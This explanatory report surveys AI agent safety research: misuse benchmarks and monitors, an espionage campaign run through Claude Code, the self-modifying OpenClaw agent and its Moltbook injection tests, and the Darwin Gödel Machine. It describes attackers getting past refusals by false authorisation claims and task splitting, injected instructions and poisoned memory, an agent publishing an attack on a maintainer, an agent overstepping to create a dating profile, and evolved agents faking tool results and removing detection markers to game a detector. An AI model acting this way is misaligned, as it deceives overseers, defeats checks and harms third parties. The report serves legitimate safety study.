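| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6 | 30.8 | 53.8 | 7.7 | 23.1 |
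| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9 | 36.5 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4 | 1.9 | 88.5 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 15.4 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 80.8 | 1.9 | 13.5 | 42.3 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4 | 9.6 | 17.3 | 9.6 | 44.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 47 of the 52 computer tasks and refused one. Even GPT-5, the most cautious, completed 22.

### The same request in chat and with a terminal

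The last two columns compare chat and agent use directly, because the requests are identical. On average, the models complied with 13% of the common prompts in chat and 28% as agents, where they saved the answer in a text file. Claude 4 Sonnet complied with two prompts in chat and eleven as an agent. But GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied less often as an agent than in chat.

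The tools may not explain the difference between the agents and the chatbots. The agents' standing instructions discouraged refusals by telling them "don't easily say FAIL, try your best to do the task" and asking for only a short reflection and a command or status code. The chatbots ran on the companies' public chat sites, which can add safety instructions. Anthropic found that such instructions on its site improved a 2026 model's handling of harmful requests. The experiment therefore compares two complete set-ups. That comparison is still useful because developers do give agents instructions that discourage refusals.

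The kind of request made a bigger difference for some models. As an agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.1% of the common prompts but only 36.5% of the computer tasks. Whether a computer task is harmful often depends on the user's purpose. People routinely turn off their own firewalls, for example, while there are few good reasons to want a recipe for cocaine. When Tian and colleagues removed the malicious purpose from the tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of them, and its completion rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. The model was evidently reacting to the stated purpose, which a real attacker can leave out.

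### Clumsiness was a safeguard

The same models completed an average of 28% of the computer tasks when they worked through the screen, compared with 65% when they used commands. They refused about as often (25% compared with 23%), so they completed fewer tasks mainly because they were less able to do them. Some agents told to turn off the firewall opened Chrome or LibreOffice instead and got stuck there.

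This protection was unlikely to last. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already almost as successful when it used the screen as when it used commands, and agents' scores on OSWorld have risen a lot since then.

Tian and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5, which they describe as a framework with better planning, memory and tool use. It completed 42.3% of the computer tasks through the screen and refused 3.9%. They conclude that such frameworks increase the risk of misuse. But UI-TARS comes with its own model, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the framework and how much to the model.

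Their claim that newer models are riskier is even weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three more tasks than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed four more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-5 completed eight fewer than GPT-4o, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed three fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

If the agent doesn't refuse, a second model might detect what it is doing. Four models monitored the agents and on average recognised 77% of the harmful computer tasks, compared with usually more than 90% of the common prompts. A single step in a computer task can look innocent. Copying someone's photos to another folder, for example, could be a backup or preparation for theft. The monitors did worse without the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, and better when they first summarised each interaction and then judged the whole pattern. The test contained only harmful tasks, so it doesn't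 measure how many innocent ones the monitors would have flagged.

### OS-Harm and RiOSWorld

*OS-Harm*, another 2025 benchmark, covers three sources of danger: a malicious user, an injected instruction and the model's own misbehaviour. It has 150 tasks on OSWorld's desktop, in programs such as an email client, a code editor and a browser. The models tested included o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All complied directly with many of the misuse requests. They were also relatively vulnerable to fixed injected instructions, which the previous section covers in more detail. Without a malicious user or an injection, they took unsafe actions only occasionally.

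Some of the tasks involve harassment or disinformation, which a check of the computer's final state can't settle. A script can confirm that the agent sent an email but not that the email is abusive. OS-Harm therefore uses an automated judge, which gives one verdict on whether the agent did the task and another on whether it behaved safely. Against human labels, the judge had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79 respectively. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people agree with, and recall *R*, the share of people's positive verdicts that the judge also reaches:

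F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the judge identifies unsafe runs with precision *P* and recall *R* both equal to 0.79. Out of 100 unsafe runs, it would miss 21, and it would wrongly flag 21 safe ones. It would still report the correct total of 100, but its verdict on any one run would be unreliable, and so would a small difference between two models.

*RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as agents on 492 risky tasks. A judge decided whether the agent had set out to take the risky action, and a script checked whether it had succeeded. The agents set out to take the action in 85% of runs and succeeded in 60%. For the 238 tasks where the risk came from the user, the rates were 81% and 59%.

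The gap between attempts and successes was widest for unethical posts on social media, where agents tried in 88% of runs and succeeded in 22%. These rates don't estimate the danger in everyday use, because the researchers favoured tasks that often went wrong and made some of them easier. In some tasks the user is careless rather than malicious, for example asking the agent to publish code that contains a password.

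### What newer models refuse

All these scores are now out of date. In September 2026 Anthropic published refusal rates for four newer models, tested without the extra filters in its products. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The Claude Code test has 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 legitimate ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each Claude Code request ten times on each model.

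| Model | Harmful computer-use tasks refused (%) | Malicious Claude Code requests refused (%) | Legitimate Claude Code requests fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7 | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8 | 83.6 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 90.7 | 96.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7 | 90.7 | 99.0 |

The tasks differ from CUAHarm's, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But Claude 4 Sonnet refused only 44% of CUAHarm's computer tasks with commands, and a gap that large probably reflects real progress.

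Opus 5 refused the most on the computer-use test and the least in Claude Code, where it was also the most helpful with legitimate work. Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones, Anthropic reported in Sonnet 5's system card.

Models may still refuse harmful requests less reliably when they act on a computer than when they chat. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, refusals learned in chat did not carry over reliably to tool use, and Anthropic gave this too little attention. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.7% of single harmful requests about elections, but refused only 85.7% of the computer-use tasks. The two sets of requests cover different subjects, though, and in longer conversations about elections the model responded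 appropriately only 90% of the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from the length of the exchange rather than from the tools.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests to agents, such as requests for help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that scored the agent's actions as well as its final reply. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either good or bad ends when they come from users OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced successors to the company's September models on 9 November.

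### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Most of these tests state the harmful purpose openly, but real attackers lie about it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

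The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the campaign into small jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Splitting up a task also made Claude 4.5 Sonnet more likely to do harm in OS-BLIND. Lying about permission may still work on newer models. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify.

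Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

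The 80–90% figure is hard to verify. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, and it can see only what people do with Claude. If the operators spent weeks building their software or checking stolen data without Claude, the human share was larger. The percentage also doesn't measure how much control the operators had, because choosing a target takes little time but shapes the rest of the operation.

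Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. The company names no victims and gives none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same group. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of cyberattacks, lists the campaign but uses Anthropic's name for the group, so its entry is hardly independent confirmation. MITRE describes the link to China only as likely.

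Anthropic has an interest in the story, since it argues that defenders now need models like Claude. But the account also shows Claude helping spies and getting facts wrong, which doesn't obviously help Anthropic sell it. The claim that attackers used Claude for much of the work is credible, though the exact share is less so.

### What an agent adds for an attacker

The clearest gain is saved labour. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, provided its time was the bottleneck. Checking for invented results reduces this gain.

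Agents are also fast, so a defender who needs an hour to respond to an alarm may be too late. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, and CUAHarm could run a model through all 104 tasks in about ten minutes.

An agent can also use ordinary programs. The spies relied mostly on freely available security tools and needed little custom malware. An agent that controls a screen can use webmail, social networks and office software too. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a political influence campaign for several weeks across simulated social networks, with obstacles such as account bans. Anthropic reports that the model scored in the range the company associates with running such operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It calls the result inconclusive because the campaign's targets were also simulated.

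An attacker using a model that can control a computer still needs a goal, access to the target, and money for accounts and computing. In the espionage campaign, people decided whom to attack and what was worth stealing. CUAHarm gives the agent a computer and its password, but a real attacker has to break in first, and even a well-resourced group with Claude's help got into only a few of its roughly 30 targets. A company that runs a closed model can also ban an attacker's accounts, as Anthropic did, but this doesn't work against someone who runs a downloadable model such as Llama 3.3 on their own machine.

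### Could a script do the same?

A reasonable objection to CUAHarm is that its tasks are too easy to matter. Most successful runs took about ten steps or fewer, and any competent administrator can turn off a firewall with one command. A script would do it faster, with no risk of refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model would make a skilled attacker more dangerous.

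But someone who can't write the script gains more from an agent, which can also adjust when a command fails. The benchmark is better evidence of a model's willingness than of its skill. A model that agrees to delete the logs on a test machine may well agree to a longer task once it can do one, and models' capabilities have grown quickly.

The espionage campaign weakens the objection further, because it too consisted largely of things that existing tools could already do. By Anthropic's account, the new part was having a model choose, run and connect those tools. Anthropic expects less experienced groups to manage similar attacks, but this case doesn't show that they can, because this group was professional and built its own software around Claude. A better test of what novices can do would give one group an agent and another only a search engine, set both the same tasks in a sandbox, and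 compare how many each completed.

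## OpenClaw: a personal agent that writes its own skills

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs continuously on its user's own machine and writes some of its own instructions. It is a harness, so the user chooses the model, either a commercial one such as Claude or one that runs locally. People usually give it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. According to AI Engineer's *OpenClaw*, a profile of the project, it can manage email and calendars, operate a browser, and work with files and shell commands.

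Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a PDF software company, created OpenClaw. He built the first version in an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). He published it in November 2025 and renamed it several times, once after Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to its trademark. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI and announced that a nonprofit foundation would look after the project, though he still makes technical decisions.

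Less than three months after OpenClaw's first commit (a saved change to the code), Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits, 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. By May the project had 373,000 stars, according to *OpenClaw*, an online guide. A star is a bookmark that anyone can add without installing anything, so these totals measure interest better than use. Figures for use are rough. On the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter estimated hundreds of thousands of users. Another cited millions of running agents, but took the figure from a website's own count and called it a bit dubious. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted the program's use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing security concerns such as data leaks.

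### An agent made of text files

OpenClaw stores most of what distinguishes one agent from another in text files on the user's disk. `MEMORY.md` holds facts about the user, and `SOUL.md` describes the agent's personality and values. The harness adds these files to the model's input in every session. A "heartbeat" runs the agent at set intervals, so it can act even when nobody has sent it a message.

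The agent may edit these files. The standard version of the personality file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, tells the model, "This file is yours to evolve." It also asks the agent to tell the user about any change, but that request is only a line in the same file, so an agent could delete it or not follow it.

`SOUL.md`, the personality file, is a standing prompt, so an edit to it has more influence on the agent than an ordinary note. A false entry in memory might give the agent a wrong address, while a new line in `SOUL.md`, such as "act first and explain later", could affect how it handles every task.

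### From a Monday inbox to a saved skill

A skill in OpenClaw is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md`, which contains written instructions, and sometimes scripts or templates. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, an unofficial guide, uses the example of a skill called `morning-catchup`. In the current version, with some invented details, its history might go like this:

1. One Monday, the user has the agent sort the inbox. After some trial and error, it archives the junk, drafts replies and lists what needs a decision.
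2. The user writes: "Make a skill called morning-catchup that runs my Monday inbox routine."
3. The model calls a tool named `skill_workshop` and supplies a name, a short description and the full instructions.
4. The harness checks the text. It refuses the skill if, for example, the file is too long or a security scanner finds a password in it. Otherwise it saves the file on the user's disk.
5. From the next turn on, the model's input includes a catalogue with the skill's name and description.
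6. The following Monday, the user writes "catch me up on my email". The model recognises the task from the description, reads the whole file and follows it, although the user never mentioned the skill.

The agent can also save or change a skill without being asked, either during a task, after difficult work that the user is likely to want again, or later, in a background review. The review starts once the conversation has used ten model calls since the last review and the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The harness then runs a copy of the conversation with an added instruction to look for reusable lessons. The copy can make at most one change, and it can't send messages or run commands because `skill_workshop` is the only tool that works in the copy.

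If the user had complained on the second Monday that the agent had missed an urgent message, the agent or the review could have added a rule about urgent mail. The harness archives any skill unused for 30 days.

### From approval to undo

OpenClaw originally treated each skill it drafted as an inactive proposal, which the user could apply, revise or reject. The project explained this choice in a June 2026 blog post, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, by saying that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does future work.

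The default changed within a few months.

| Version | Background learning by default | When a learned change takes effect | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Off | After someone reviews and applies it | Reject the proposal |
| 2026.10.4 (October) | On | At once | No saved copy of the old skill |
| Current | On | At once | Restore one of the last ten versions |

The first row comes from an earlier edition of *Self-learning*, a page in OpenClaw's manual, which said that learning would not "silently change agent behavior". In the current edition, changes apply immediately, with an undo button. Users can still switch to a mode that saves background changes as drafts for them to approve first.

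Saving old versions is an improvement on the October release. Undo also avoids the stream of approval requests that users learn to click through. But undo only helps users who notice the change. The notice appears in OpenClaw's control panel, and notices in messaging apps are off by default, so someone who talks to the agent only on WhatsApp may never see one.

An administrator can limit an OpenClaw agent to a list of approved skills, but skills the agent wrote itself bypass the list, according to *Skill Workshop*, the current manual page on the feature. To block them, the administrator has to archive them one at a time or turn the whole feature off.

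### Two days on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, launched in January 2026 and modelled on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote there. Researchers could use it to observe what agents change about themselves when they read other agents' posts.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports a 48-hour experiment with OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory used four open models and wrote three starting versions of `SOUL.md`. The low-safety version told the agent to trust everyone, the medium one called for limited checks, and the high-safety one made verification mandatory.

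The agents kept what they learned in six forms: the running context, new text files, logs, changes to Python code, edits to the personality file `SOUL.md`, and edits to skills. This makes monitoring harder, because someone who watches only `SOUL.md` will miss the other five.

Whether an agent rewrote its personality depended heavily on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 was particularly active, while weaker models read the posts but did not edit their files. Agents that started with the high-safety file mostly kept it unchanged. Liu and colleagues measured how many lines changed, not how often an agent decided to make a change. No one requested the individual edits, but OpenClaw's standard template invites the agent to update the file.

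To test safety, the researchers built 30 prompt-injection attacks. Twelve hid instructions in pages that looked like part of the OpenClaw platform. The other 18 used fake versions of sites such as banks and patient portals to try to get the agent to hand over its system prompt and access key. The researchers tested each model before and after giving it the `SOUL.md` that MiniMax-M2.1 had edited from the medium version.

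| Model | Attack success rate before (%) | Attack success rate after (%) | Successful attacks out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1, then 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36.7 | 33.3 | 11, then 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 7, then 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.3 | 33.3 | 16, then 10 |

The evidence is too weak to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that self-modification on Moltbook preserved safety. Three of the four models used a file that another model had written. Only MiniMax was tested with its own edits, and the difference there was a single attack. The test also covered only the personality file, `SOUL.md`, because the other five forms of self-modification were too hard to reproduce. An agent could have a more cautious personality file and still have a dangerous new script.

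The improvement probably also depends on what the agents read. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness, which the researchers attribute to human interference in the forum. MiniMax may have written a more careful file because it had read so many warnings. A forum that praised speed and obedience might have had the opposite effect.

### When the feedback rewards the wrong thing

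The same team tested memory in a different harness and found that self-modification can make an agent much less safe. They gave agents records of past actions and the feedback on each, then a new request. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. A customer service agent, for example, might learn that refunds earn good ratings and start offering them without permission.

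For ten of the eleven models, adding the memories raised the rate of unsafe behavior in the service cases from at most 10% to between 90% and 100%. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any of the four fields, with or without the memories. A safety warning in the prompt helped only a little, and the other ten models still behaved unsafely in 70% to 100% of the service cases.

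These rates come from about ten cases per field, which the researchers designed to bring out the problem. They are good evidence that a misleading record can change an agent's behaviour, but they don't estimate how often such a record would build up in ordinary use. A record can mislead even if every entry is true. Customers do like refunds, and the harm comes from the agent treating their ratings as the goal.

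Another test is closer to how OpenClaw's skills work. Each agent wrote a tool for one task, saved it, and then received a similar but more sensitive task. It reused the tool with an unsafe result in 24% to 56% of the 25 cases, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues compare this with 0% before self-modification, which was inevitable because an agent with no saved tool can't reuse one. A fairer baseline would be how often the result is unsafe when an agent writes a new tool for the sensitive task.

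The researchers also tried reminding agents to treat all code with suspicion. With the reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted malicious code from the internet 3% of the time, down from 86%, but it still reused its own tools unsafely 40% of the time. This may be because inspecting malicious code can reveal the harmful part, whereas a tool the agent wrote itself may have been safe for its first task and unsafe only for the second.

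### Harm to people who never installed it

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent known as Rathbun submitted code to a software project. One of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, rejected the code. The agent then published an attack on that maintainer.

Most early warnings concerned users who might lose their own passwords or money, but the case drew attention to the risk to other people. An essayist who wrote about OpenClaw's dangers argued on Hacker News that its potential to hurt others matters more, since an agent might attack someone even without being explicitly told to. Others replied that a hijacked agent can also harm outsiders, because the user's machine may hold an employer's passwords and private details about friends.

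How much blame the operator deserves depends partly on the agent's instructions, which can't be determined from the published attack. The operator might have told the agent to fight back when someone rejects its work. The agent might have added that instruction to `SOUL.md`, its personality file, or the model might have written the attack without any such instruction. To tell which happened, investigators would need the file and a dated record of who wrote each part. OpenClaw keeps a similar record for learned skills, including who made each change and why. For `SOUL.md`, the template relies on the agent to tell the user about changes.

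The same month, reporters described a less hostile case. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up an agent to explore its abilities and join platforms made for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. He hadn't asked for this, and he said the profile didn't represent him accurately. It would also have misled anyone who contacted it. No attacker was involved, and the agent was arguably following a broad instruction.

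### Errors that outlive the session

Suppose the `morning-catchup` skill contains the rule "archive everything from no-reply addresses". The rule works on the Monday when the agent writes it, because all the no-reply messages that day are advertisements. Two months later, the user's bank sends a fraud warning from a no-reply address, and the agent archives that too. The log of that session will show that the agent followed its instructions correctly.

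Chen and colleagues recommend distinguishing the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered the system. With a self-written skill, the two can be months apart. An investigator then has to find out when the rule appeared in the skill and what the agent was reading at the time.

A planted instruction can last in the same way. Some attacks in Liu and colleagues' test tried to plant a secret passphrase in the agent's long-term memory for an attacker to use later. The review that writes skills also works from the whole conversation, including any web pages the agent read. It can't send the user's files to a stranger, but it might save a stranger's advice as a skill, and a later session with all the usual tools could follow it. A later section covers such attacks, including EvoMAL.

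A simple calculation shows how much persistence can matter. Suppose an agent runs one session a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of picking up a harmful instruction. If the instruction disappears when the session ends, the expected number of affected sessions in a year is 365 × 0.001, or about 0.4. If it goes into a file that every session loads, and nobody removes it, session *n* is affected with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The expected number is then

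(1 − 0.999¹) + (1 − 0.999²) + … + (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵) ≈ 59.

The daily risk is the same, but the harm is about 160 times greater. A user who checked the file every 30 days and caught every fault would reduce the total to about six sessions. A faulty skill does less damage than a faulty `SOUL.md` at the same rate, because the agent loads a skill only for matching tasks.

Public skills can carry the same problem. On ClawHub, where OpenClaw users share skills, the *Self Improvement* skill records errors and lessons for later sessions. ClawHub's security scan warns on the skill's page that incorrect entries, secrets and text resembling instructions can persist. It recommends that the user review entries before the agent promotes them to its permanent files.

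### Open files and security fixes

OpenClaw's defenders have a good case that its self-modification is unusually easy to inspect. Anyone can examine the code, and the user owns the files. Practice Overflow's *The Agent Loop and Skills* points out that users can open `MEMORY.md` and read what the agent has stored about them. A company that keeps an agent's memory on its own servers may show users less. Users can also correct a bad rule in a skill by deleting the sentence, which they can't do with unwanted behavior stored in a model's weights.

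But the files protect only people who read them. Supporters also sometimes overstate the privacy benefit. The AI Bridges' *OpenClaw* says users' data stays with them and no company stores their conversations. This may be true with a local model, but with a commercial one, OpenClaw sends the conversation to the model's provider, and sends it again for a background review.

Some users limit what the agent can reach. One Hacker News commenter runs it on an old MacBook with no access to personal accounts except a family calendar and a key for one service. The agent can still do scheduled jobs, but it can't answer the user's email. Another commenter argued that people will keep taking the risk until someone offers a safe alternative that is just as easy to set up.

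The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw's code under an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). By version 2026.8.1, the developers had fixed everything they could act on. Some flaws involved permissions that didn't carry over correctly when an agent passed a request through several steps. In others, the program checked one file or action and then used a different one.

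According to the release notes for the same version, also called 2.0, OpenClaw's developers improved the scanner to detect an injected instruction split across several lines of a skill. They also removed, by default, the approval prompts for skill proposals, which they considered redundant. An audit can correct faulty permission checks, but it can't prevent a model from being misled by a persuasive web page. A scanner would also be unlikely to reject the no-reply rule, which contains no malicious code or suspicious wording.

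Malicious skills written by other people also remain a problem. In June 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several on ClawHub, including two that delivered programs for stealing information from Macs.

A sandbox would limit the damage from both kinds of skill, but version 2.0 didn't turn one on by default. OpenClaw also doesn't give sandboxed sessions the tool for writing skills, so an agent can extend itself only outside the sandbox. A cautious user can let the agent learn on a separate machine with harmless data, read the resulting skills, and copy only the good ones to the agent that handles real email.

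## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

OpenClaw writes its own notes and skills, but people write its harness, the program that runs it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a research system from 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own harness code, and each new version can edit the code again.

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003. It was a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, explains how it would work. One part of the program searches for a formal proof that a rewrite would increase the machine's expected utility, roughly how well it can be expected to do at its goal from then on. When it finds a proof, it makes the change.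 The machine runs only once, so it can't try a change and start again, and searching for proofs takes time it could have spent on its goal.

Such a machine would never adopt a change that made it worse at its stated goal, though the goal itself could be bad. But useful proofs are out of reach. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as a tool for running tests, can help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces proof with testing. The system makes a change, measures the result on a coding benchmark, and keeps every version that still runs and can edit code. The "Darwin" in the name refers to evolution, which this process resembles.

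### One generation

The system starts with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has a shell and an editor that can only show or replace whole files. Each new agent comes about in five steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from the archive, the collection of all working agents so far.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
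3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child that can still edit code gets 50 more, and the most promising children get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, about half of the child agents passed the last step. The useful edits were ones a human programmer might make. One let the editor show selected lines of a file, and another let it replace a single passage. Later versions tried a task several times and had a model pick the best answer.

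In step 2, o1 also sees the official tests that determine whether a task counts as solved. It could have included the answers in its request, and the parent could then have written them into the child. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

The agents can't edit the selection program or the archive. For each agent *i*, selection depends on its benchmark score *αᵢ*, between 0 and 1, and on *nᵢ*, the number of its children that can still edit code. The formula first converts the score into

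*sᵢ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*αᵢ* − 0.5))),

which rises steeply around a score of 50%. It then divides by the number of children plus one:

*wᵢ* = *sᵢ* / (1 + *nᵢ*).

The chance of selection is *wᵢ* divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. (An agent with a perfect score is no longer eligible.) Suppose the archive holds only two agents:

| Agent | Score (%) | Working children | *s* | *w* | Chance of selection (%) |
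|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 50 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 32 |
| Weaker | 30 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 68 |

The weaker agent is about twice as likely to become the next parent, because the system has already tried eight variations on the stronger one. If it had tried none on either, the stronger agent would have an 81% chance of being chosen. Choosing weaker agents sometimes matters because a good agent can descend from a mediocre one. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

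### From 20% to 50%, with the same model

SWE-bench tests agents on fixing real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot tests them on programming exercises in several languages. After 80 rounds, the best SWE-bench score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A leading open-source agent designed by people for the same model scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

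Zhang and colleagues also ran weakened versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from the small set of tasks used during evolution.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, small set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
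| Archive, but the top scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit hampered everything after it. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents do the editing, added less than the archive did. The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and a version in which the original agent made every edit still gained 19. The 11-point difference is hard to interpret because the full run cost about $22,000 and the weakened runs about $10,000 each, and there was only one full run on SWE-bench.

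The winning agent's scores also slightly overstate its ability, because the best of 80 agents on a small set of tasks is there partly by luck. This probably explains much of the fall from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench score has not been checked on new tasks in this way.

The best agent ran on the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the first, with unchanged weights, so the whole gain came from Python code that a person can read. The researchers could therefore run the finished harness with other models.

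| Benchmark and model | Starting harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in evolution) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in evolution) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The SWE-bench improvements clearly carried over to other models. Zhang and colleagues say the Polyglot improvements did too, but that gain was about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. The harness evolved on SWE-bench did much better when they moved it to Polyglot with o3-mini, scoring 28.9%. This is good evidence that the system had not just memorised SWE-bench answers.

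### The agent that removed the markers

The researchers noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes faked tool calls when its input grew very long. It wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without running anything. In one log, it listed six tests that had never run, reported that they had all passed in 0.001 seconds, and explained what each one confirmed. The log then became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its code as tested, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with academic researchers.

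Sakana AI describes this as reward hacking. That seems too strong for the faked logs, because SWE-bench runs its own tests and a made-up pass earned no points. The description fits what happened next better.

The researchers ran the system for another 150 rounds with the new goal of stopping the faking. To detect it, they had the harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A model imitating earlier tool use would tend to copy the markers into its own text, so the detector looked for them there. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to one point for showing no faked tool use, and then up to one more for really using tools each time the harness called the model.

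Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several fixes, such as deleting a tool result from the text when no tool had run.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits to the starting agent. The second edit replaced the markers with a differently formatted record, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the detector had nothing to find, so the model could keep faking tool use and still get a perfect score.

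The researchers caught this by reading the edit that produced agent 114, which they could do because the archive stores each agent's code and ancestry. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have picked the wrong agent. They had also hidden the detector's code from the agents during editing, and they report that such cheating was more common when the code was not hidden. But the detector relied on markers in code that the agents could still change.

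This is objective hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. It doesn't require an intention to cheat. A comment in agent 114's code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine cleanup. A system that selects for high scores will keep a change that defeats the measure as well as one that fixes the underlying problem.

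### Safety code has to earn its place

In an editable harness, a confirmation rule or a spending limit is code that the agent can change like any other. The DGM's selection process directly protects only the ability to edit code, by discarding any child agent that loses it. Other features last only if they help the score or no edit happens to remove them.

Suppose an agent has a rule that it must ask before deleting files. Nobody answers during a benchmark, so the agent gets stuck on some tasks and scores 45%. Its child, which lacks the rule, scores 50%. Under the DGM's formula, *s* is 0.378 for the original agent and 0.500 for the child. If both have the same number of children, the one without the rule is about a third more likely to be chosen as a parent. Its descendants then inherit code that lacks the rule.

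A rule can also disappear even if following it doesn't lower the agent's score. If each edit has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance that it survives 50 successive edits is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Restoring the rule afterwards wouldn't raise the score, so selecting agents by score wouldn't favor those that restore it.

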